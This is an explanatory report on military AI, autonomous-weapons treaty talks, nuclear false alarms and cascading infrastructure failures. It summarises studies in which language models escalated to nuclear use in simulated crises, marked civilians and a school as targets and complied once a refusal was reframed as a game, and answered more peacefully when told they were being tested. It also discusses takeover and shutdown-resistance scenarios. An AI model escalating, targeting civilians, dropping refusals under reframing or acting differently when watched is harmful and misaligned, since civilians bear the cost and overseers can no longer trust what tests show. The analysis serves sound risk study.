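A war is one of the few things that could black out a large country for months, and it could also kill a million people directly. Armed forces are increasingly using AI to fly drones, choose targets and analyse warnings of attack. The general laws of war apply to all these uses. Since 2013, governments have been discussing special rules for weapons that choose their own targets, but they have not yet agreed on any binding ones.

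### Thirteen years of talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after a person switches it on. In November 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

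The members created a formal group of experts in 2016. In 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they asked the experts to draft parts of a possible agreement, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a binding treaty by 2026.

On November 21, 2026, after a week of UN talks in Geneva, nations agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had wanted to start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the text. The United States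 had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. The experts must also still decide what the rules will require, such as how much control a person must have over each attack. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

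### What armed forces built meanwhile

| Years | UN talks | Weapons and plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Members agree to discuss autonomous weapons and hold a first meeting | Israel's Harpy, which finds and attacks radars by itself, is already about 20 years old |
| 2016–2017 | Members create a formal group of experts | American jets release 103 small drones that fly as a swarm in a test |
| 2019–2020 | Members adopt 11 nonbinding principles | Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, appear in Libya |
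| 2023 | Experts start drafting parts of an agreement | The Pentagon plans to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years |
| 2026 | Members agree to develop rules by 2028 | The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command |

Nobody has established whether the drones in Libya killed anyone without an operator's involvement. Activists cited by ABC News say armed forces have used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts but have not deployed them widely.

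Radio jamming gives armies a strong reason to make drones more autonomous. A pilot can't steer a drone by radio once the enemy jams the link, so manufacturers in Ukraine and Russia have added software that locks onto a target and steers the drone for the last part of its flight.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new American Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), at the same level as those that run American forces in Europe and the Pacific. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission covers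 unmanned systems in general, so many of its drones may still have remote pilots.

If both timetables hold, the command will be operating before the UN experts' deadline. It will then have a four-star commander, suppliers and career paths for robotics specialists. This kind of entrenchment, which Collingridge described, would make it harder for the United States to accept strict limits.

Autonomy also means that the number of pilots no longer limits the number of attacks. If each drone attack takes a pilot half an hour, 1,000 pilots working eight hours can carry out 16,000 attacks a day. If one person can launch 1,000 autonomous drones at once, the limit is the supply of drones, and Ukraine alone made more than a million small ones in 2024. Most drones miss or crash, so killing a million people this way would take many millions of them and probably a government that chose to attack civilians,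 whereas a war between nuclear powers could kill that many in an hour.

### How automation could enlarge a war

Faster weapons leave less time to decide. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 100 kilometres in about a minute, too little time for a commander to consult anyone. The commander may therefore let software respond automatically. If each side suspects that the other has done this, both have a reason to strike sooner.

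Automated systems can also trigger each other, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. Suppose one country programs its patrol drones to fire at any radar that locks onto them, and its neighbour programs its air defences to lock onto any drone that comes close. Each rule is defensive, but together they could start a battle that neither government chose, and no neutral authority could pause the fighting the way a stock exchange pauses trading.

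Attacks on warning and communication networks are especially dangerous because some satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A country might jam a satellite to protect its conventional missiles, and its opponent might take this as preparation for a nuclear strike. Attackers could also feed false reports into a network, for instance by breaking its encryption. Officials could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack, as they might have if the NSA's November outage had come during a confrontation with Russia or China.

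### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Nuclear command depends on sensors that warn of an attack, people who judge the warning, and communications that carry a leader's orders. Its sensors and computers have failed badly at least twice.

On November 9, 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning computer. The air force launched fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within about six minutes, duty officers had checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a missile, and concluded that the alarm was false.

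On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

The American officers had a second source of evidence that did not pass through the faulty computer. Petrov had none, because ground radars could not yet have detected missiles that far away, so he relied on his judgement of what a real attack would look like. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so it is uncertain how close the world came to war. But the American officers and Petrov each took several minutes to assess their alarms, and a missile from a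 nearby submarine could arrive in perhaps 10 to 15 minutes.

A better warning system might produce fewer false alarms and still increase the danger if officers question the remaining ones less. Suppose a system produces two serious false alarms in a decade, and officers believe 1 in 100 such alarms. The chance that they believe at least one in that decade is about 2 percent. If a better system produces only one, but officers trust it more and believe 1 in 20, the chance is 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system made the same kind of mistake.

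### Promises to keep humans in control

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed the principle.

No inspector checks these promises, and they cover only the final decision. The computers that failed in 1979 and 1983 did not make that decision either. A president who had only a few minutes and an AI summary to go on would still keep the promise, but would have little chance to notice an error. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but such systems already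 advise human strategists.

AI companies' own limits have a similar gap. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that the companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons divert attention from the tools the companies are helping to build now, which select and rank targets for people to approve.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested what advice such systems might give by having five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated at first. The models chose peaceful actions more often, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Those models are now obsolete, and one had no safety training.

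In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes randomly replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a simulated accident. No model made a concession. The higher figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats and other signals, not use.

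GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This fits the worry about shorter decision times, though the scenarios differed in other ways too. The games also rewarded aggression more than a real crisis would, because each had a winner and the losing side faced no real deaths.

The newest of these experiments, by Jensen and colleagues, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios written by experts, with different countries in the leading role, and asked each question five times. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

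Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, the chance that it would do so during a game would be

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28 percent.

That is still far below 64 to 86 percent, so the opponents, deadlines and prospect of losing probably account for much of the remaining difference. The models in an earlier experiment, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), chose to escalate even less often, in only 1 of more than 700 decisions, although they could also match an opponent's move or negotiate.

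The models that Jensen and colleagues tested were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A general who asked such a model the same question twice could therefore get a nuclear threat and then a peaceful proposal. However, the study has no human baseline, and its multiple-choice questions left out options such as private talks with the opponent.

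### A test of target choice

Armed forces can also use language models to find targets. The testing company Vals AI gave models three tasks for *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). The models marked targets in mostly computer-generated drone images of battlefields based on the war in Ukraine. They reported whether people were visible below a drone, and were shown the results of a strike after each positive report. They ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where an American strike in February 2026 hit a school beside a military complex and killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children.

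The models usually complied. They often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and most continued after seeing casualties. When a model refused, telling it the task was a game almost always changed its answer. No company's filters blocked a request.

EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) gives figures for some of the 14 models. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of trials under ordinary instructions and in 72 percent when told it was playing a game, a difference of one trial out of 32. Three OpenAI models never marked the school under ordinary instructions but did so in 28 to 41 percent of trials presented as a game.

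These results are good evidence that the safeguards are weak, but they don't show how dangerous the models would be in a weapon. Vals AI did not measure accuracy under real conditions or ask the models to order a strike. It also considers general-purpose models impractical for live targeting for now, because they respond too slowly and need more computing power than a drone can carry. A more immediate risk is that someone could use them to label battlefield footage for training a smaller targeting system. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced work on further safeguards.

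Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt included one extra sentence saying that the models were being tested for alignment with human values. Models may therefore seem more peaceful than they would be in real use if they recognise a safety test, or more aggressive if they think a simulated crisis is a game.

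### What automation could improve

Automation could also prevent some of these dangers. A system that compared data from satellites, radars and other sensors within seconds might have dismissed the 1979 alarm before any aircraft took off. An autonomous weapon does not panic or seek revenge, and its makers could program it to hold fire until somebody shot at it. Missile defences may also have to act faster than any person can.

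*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that refusing to use AI for analysis would also be risky, because leaders would rely on narrower evidence. Simulations could help them see where a crisis tends to get out of control. This is a good argument for using AI to prepare plans in peacetime, when experts have months to question the results. It is a weaker argument for using AI to advise leaders during a crisis, when an unstable answer could do the most harm.

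Current AI systems may not be reliable enough for larger military roles. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes Amodei, whose company offered to help the Pentagon improve autonomous weapons, as saying that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous ones. The article adds that self-driving taxis needed millions of miles of driving data and still work only in carefully mapped areas, and that AI models have had no similar preparation for combat.

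The most serious objection to a treaty is that nobody could verify compliance. An inspector can count missile silos, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's permission to fire, and an update could change that in minutes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* similarly argues that no method can yet confirm that a military AI model used for advice will avoid catastrophic escalation. A ban might therefore bind only careful countries and leave them at a disadvantage. Opponents of American AI laws make the same argument about competition.

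The objection is weaker against rules that countries would want to follow anyway. An army gains something by cheating on a drone ban, but no government benefits from starting a nuclear war because of a computer error. Requiring a person and an independent sensor to confirm a warning before a launch protects the country that does it, even if its rival does not.

### Could there have been a treaty earlier?

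Delay raised the risk only if governments could have agreed on something better. Governments have agreed on weapons bans quickly before. Members of the same UN convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies depended on them. When the members failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate one outside the convention, and 122 of them signed it 14 months later.

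Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could probably have done the same. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for more talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave it. A similar treaty might have discouraged some manufacturers of autonomous weapons and made the weapons less acceptable, but it would not have bound the armies most likely to use them in a very large war.

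A binding treaty that included Russia and the United States was probably not achievable, because both have resisted one and the war in Ukraine has made drones more valuable to every army. The delay in the UN talks has therefore probably added little to catastrophic risk so far, although it may add more if autonomous weapons become common before 2028.

The case is different for nuclear command. In 1971, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. Without giving up any weapons, nuclear powers could have extended that kind of agreement to failures of AI systems and promised to keep at least one warning channel that does not depend on AI.

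If the chance that a false alarm starts a nuclear war is 0.1 percent a year, such measures would reduce it by a fifth, and the war would kill 100 million people, then each year of delay adds 0.001 × 0.2 × 100 million = 20,000 expected deaths. Nobody can measure the first two numbers, but the measures are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the true number of expected deaths is a hundred times smaller.

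## How the cases compare and whether such failures can threaten humanity

The eight delays, from Europe's AI Act to nuclear warning systems, differ greatly in length and in how much harm they could do.

| Case | What came late | Length of delay | Feasible earlier? | Did delay cause or enlarge harm? | How far harm could reach | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Act | Duties on high-risk systems | 12 to 16 months | Partly, since standards were missing | Possibly, for individuals | Mostly one person at a time | Mostly |
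| American frontier AI law | Incident reports, audits, limits on releases | About 1 year for California's reports, at least 3 for audits | Yes for reports, less so for release tests | Possibly, through late warnings | Mass deaths or loss of control | Not after a loss of control |
| Pacing frontier AI | Auditors, measurements, legal powers | Still mostly missing | Mostly | None shown | Human extinction | No |
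| Finance | Software repairs, staged updates | Over 2 years since CrowdStrike | Yes | Plausibly, at some banks | Worldwide payment failures | Yes, if records survive |
| Encryption | Requirements to buy post-quantum products | About 1 year | Yes, once certified products existed | Probably exposed more messages | Secrets worldwide | Not for recorded messages |
| Hospitals | Patches, login checks, duties on suppliers | 8 weeks to over 18 months | Yes | Yes, in WannaCry | Perhaps 100,000 deaths in a national outage | Systems yes, deaths no |
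| Power grids | Cold protection, voltage rules, security standards | 2½ to almost 11 years | Yes | Yes in Texas, probably in Spain | A million deaths if power stays off for months | Grids yes, deaths no |
| Autonomous weapons and nuclear command | A weapons treaty, safeguards on warning systems | 13 years of talks on weapons | Probably not a treaty with the great powers, but safeguards were | Little so far | 100 million deaths or more | No |

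The evidence that delay causes harm is strongest in the cases where the least harm was possible. English hospitals lost thousands of appointments because of late patches, and a late rule left Texan power plants exposed to the cold, but both countries recovered. Late rules on nuclear warning systems have no known victims. That is weak evidence of safety, because a catastrophe on that scale might happen only once. The well-documented cases also can't simply be scaled up, because a failed hospital or substation could lead to a million deaths only if the failure spread.

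### The arithmetic of cascades

Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to m failures in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

| m | Expected total | Expected total if m rises by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.7 |
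| 0.9 | 10 | 20 |

Making systems slightly more dependent on each other doubles the damage when m is 0.9 but barely increases it when m is 0.5. Backups reduce the damage in the same uneven way, so they help most in systems where m is already close to 1.

Two networks that look safe separately can have an m close to 1 when combined, where m is the average number of further failures each failure causes. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the model to several kinds of failure that cause each other. Suppose each power failure causes an average of 0.5 further power failures and 0.4 communications failures, and each communications failure causes 0.5 further communications failures and 0.4 power failures. An engineer who studied either network alone would find m = 0.5 and expect two failures in total, including the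 first. For the two together, m is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. If better batteries reduced the failures each network causes in the other from 0.4 to 0.3, the expected total would fall to 5.

When m is above 1, the expected total has no limit in this model, but most cascades can still stop early. If m is 1.1 and the number of further failures varies at random around that average, about 82 percent of cascades die out. The other 18 percent grow until little is left to fail. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) predicts two separate groups of blackouts above this point, small ones and enormous ones. An operator could therefore see only small failures for years in a system capable of total collapse. The paper also discusses a conjecture that power grids drift towards m = 1. A plausible reason is that spare capacity looks wasteful in a year without a blackout, so utilities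 use it up as demand grows.

Real grids usually stay well below that point. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, grouped 10,942 line failures from 14 years at a North American utility into 6,687 cascades. About 84 percent stopped at the first step. The average cascade had 1.6 failures, which corresponds to an m of at most 0.39. But half of the later steps spread more than 100 miles along the network, so an operator who isolated only the area around a broken line would often miss the next failure.

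The utility's data also contradict the assumption that m stays constant. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) found that a cascade becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. Only about one in six got past the first step, but the curve that best fits the data implies that 38 percent of those got past the second step, and about half of that smaller group got past the third. During storms, 3.7 percent of cascades reached ten steps or more, compared with 0.4 percent at other times. Although it makes little difference to the people without power, some of these may not be true cascades, because Dobson grouped failures by time and a storm can break several lines in a row without any line causing the next to fail.

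The formula also leaves out repairs, the size of each failure and the physics of the systems. In Microsoft's email outage, for example, m rose as more servers froze. Networks that depend on each other can also collapse abruptly where a single network would degrade gradually, according to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). In Italy's 2003 blackout, the loss of power disrupted communications, which made the blackout spread faster. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009) reports that a single network with a few very well-connected hubs withstands random failures better than a more even one, but that hubs make networks more fragile when two of them depend on each other.

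A common-mode failure like CrowdStrike's can do great damage even if no failure spreads from one system to another (m = 0). If N systems fail at the start, the expected total is N/(1 − m), so the effects of shared software and tight coupling multiply. Using different suppliers reduces N, while spare capacity and manual methods reduce m. If either kind of measure is delayed, the other has to achieve a larger reduction to keep the expected total the same.

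### Do the costs of delay multiply?

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the possibility of cascades affects when governments should act. If a risk spreads quickly and exponentially, the downsides of postponing action are often "multiplicative", while those of acting early are often "linear and additive". They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when there is the least evidence to justify it. The case for strong measures can therefore weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the measures no longer work. They would let regulators tighten a safety standard when interim tests find a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results.

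The case for acting early depends on how the harm grows. Suppose a fault in a widely used AI tool has reached 100 organisations, costs each of them $10,000, and the number affected doubles every week. Stopping it after two weeks limits the loss to $4 million, while stopping it after eight weeks allows a loss of $256 million. If the precaution costs $2 million a week, acting six weeks earlier costs $12 million and saves $252 million. But if the fault reaches only 100 more organisations each week, acting six weeks earlier saves just $6 million, half the cost of the precaution.

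The harm from delay grew rapidly with WannaCry because the program copied itself from computer to computer, so a kill switch on the first evening prevented far more damage than one a week later would have. In most of the other cases, the risk builds steadily. Each further year of delay on encryption or grid equipment adds about as much exposure as the last. A blackout does spread explosively, but it finishes spreading in seconds, before any regulator can act. A second year without a voltage rule therefore adds about as much risk as the first, because a blackout can start in either year.

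Frontier AI is the most important case in which the harm from delay could multiply, because the hazard may keep doubling as models improve. AI speeding up AI research is the kind of feedback loop Kolt and colleagues describe.

The harm from acting early can also multiply. CrowdStrike's hurried update did damage worldwide, and an early requirement to adopt the encryption method SIKE would have spread a hidden weakness across the internet. Acting early is much safer when people can introduce a measure in stages and reverse it. Kolt and colleagues partly address this problem by calling for rules that change as new information arrives. They also criticise the AI Act for defining systemic risk through effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", since few people foresee the path of a cascade.

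### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and contrasts it with accumulative risk. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

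Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer believe official information do not cooperate with efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

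Whether existential risk is decisive or accumulative affects which delays matter. If it is decisive, it depends almost entirely on the rules for frontier models, and postponing duties on credit scoring or police software adds practically nothing. If it is accumulative, those duties matter a little, because they protect the trust and stability that a society needs in a crisis. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear materials. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of regulators that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system.

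One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its potential. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent, and the same connections helped countries recover by letting them share research and vaccines. The scenario is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to simulate how the disruptions interact and to look for early signs that a society is close to a threshold, but nobody yet knows where such a threshold lies.

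### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree that such gradual harms are serious but think they are unlikely to be existential. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt, as they did to electricity and the internet. They want policy to focus on resilience, which they define, following earlier scholars, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". This includes acting before a shock to limit the damage, and repairing and recovering afterwards.

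Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building expertise in government and requiring transparency from developers
- defences that help whatever AI becomes, such as early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading access to AI through competition and openly released models

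They consider the first three worthwhile under any view of AI, but acknowledge that wider access could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, because the knowledge is already widespread and a single theft or leak could defeat the policy. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one could also affect them all. They also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. That criticism applies to most probabilities from experts and forecasters, and is a reason to prefer measures that are useful across a wide range of probabilities.

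Early cybersecurity gives their argument some support. Self-spreading worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers could take down major websites. Companies responded with safer software, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. However, the transition was painful, and slow patching still allowed WannaCry to spread long after these methods were available.

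In their later writing, they are more worried about whether governments will build resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they warned that hospitals, schools and power grids were poorly defended, and called governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They expect governments that neglect resilience to impose harsher and less effective restrictions later. Their argument against controlling models therefore does not support postponing governance in general. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the American research organisation RAND, also wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy.

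In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the "most neglected component" of defences against AI risk and accepted that slowing change can provide valuable time. They therefore partly agree with people who want to pace AI. Both sides want time, but Kapoor and colleagues want to use more of it to make hospitals, grids and public institutions resilient.

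*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes much of the normal-technology view, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI systems without making them share human goals. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) concedes that the normal-technology view holds only until a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves it. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic makes such a break more plausible. Kapoor and colleagues point out that progress is fastest on tasks with checkable answers, and that in their own first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Neither result settles how soon AI could run a whole research programme.

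Resilience is a strong defence against accidents such as a storm or a faulty update, but a weaker one against an intelligent opponent, who can also attack the backups and the repair crews. If an AI system had more control over infrastructure than the people trying to regain it, those people might have no chance to recover.

### From catastrophe to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that links between sectors are not enough to show that a failure will become global, since spare equipment, skilled staff and alternative suppliers can stop it from spreading. Even a global failure would not by itself end humanity.

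The most direct route is starvation. If power stayed off across several continents, pumps, refrigeration and food deliveries would fail, and many millions could die. The step from mass death to extinction is the weakest, because roughly 700 million people already live without electricity and many of them grow at least some of their own food. They would suffer from the loss of trade and medicine, but they would not all die.

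*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States could feed itself without crops, fish or foreign trade. Large food reserves would give it time to produce food in other ways, and its varied industry might keep running without imports. The study deliberately assumes that infrastructure is undamaged, which would not be true if the grid collapsed. But a grid collapse would leave the fields intact, so survival would be much harder only if a disaster destroyed both the grid and the fields.

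Nuclear war could threaten humanity by wrecking cities and filling the upper atmosphere with smoke that blocks sunlight. An infrastructure failure might start such a war if officers mistook it for an attack, but officers have so far recognised false alarms in time. Even if a war killed billions, some countries far from the fighting, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, might still be able to grow food.

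A pandemic that struck while hospitals were offline is another possible route to extinction. But even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 survivors. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be hard for AI to cause human extinction, and he worries more about pandemics and nuclear war themselves.

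Humanity could also survive but never rebuild, which would still be an existential catastrophe. The weakest step in the argument for this route, which includes Kasirzadeh's scenario, is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Survivors would have books, tools and refined metals, but less coal and oil near the surface than their ancestors had. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people, but nobody has observed a recovery from the loss of 99 percent of the world's population. Recovery seems likely but not certain.

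Loss of control to AI differs from the other cases because its permanence is the easier part to explain. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI system in control would have no need to hurry, since it could kill the survivors of a first disaster later. The case for this risk is weakest at the earlier steps, on whether an AI system would seek control and whether it could take and keep it from people who resisted.

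Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an infrastructure failure that kills a million people is 1 percent over a decade, that 1 in 100 such failures leads to a global collapse, and that 1 in 100 collapses is permanent. The existential risk is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A delay that doubled the chance of the initial failure would add another one in a million. Now suppose the chance of losing control to AI is also 1 percent, and that 9 in 10 such losses are permanent. That risk is 0.9 percent, or 9,000 times as large. The first figure may be too low even if each of its three probabilities is right on average, because they can rise together. For example, a war that destroys a power grid also kills the people who would repair it. But the existential risk from infrastructure failure would still be far smaller than the risk from losing control to AI, unless the chance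 of losing control were tiny.

Infrastructure matters to this last route mainly because people may need to switch an AI system off. Suppose utilities and banks hand over more of their operations to AI each year, and the staff who knew the manual methods retire. If the AI later behaves dangerously, disconnecting it could cause a blackout or payment failure, so operators may leave it running. The weakest step is the assumption that people would let this dependence grow everywhere without keeping an alternative. Some hospitals had to relearn paper records during an attack, which suggests that individual organisations can easily become this dependent. Operators could practise running without AI now, while they still employ people who know how.
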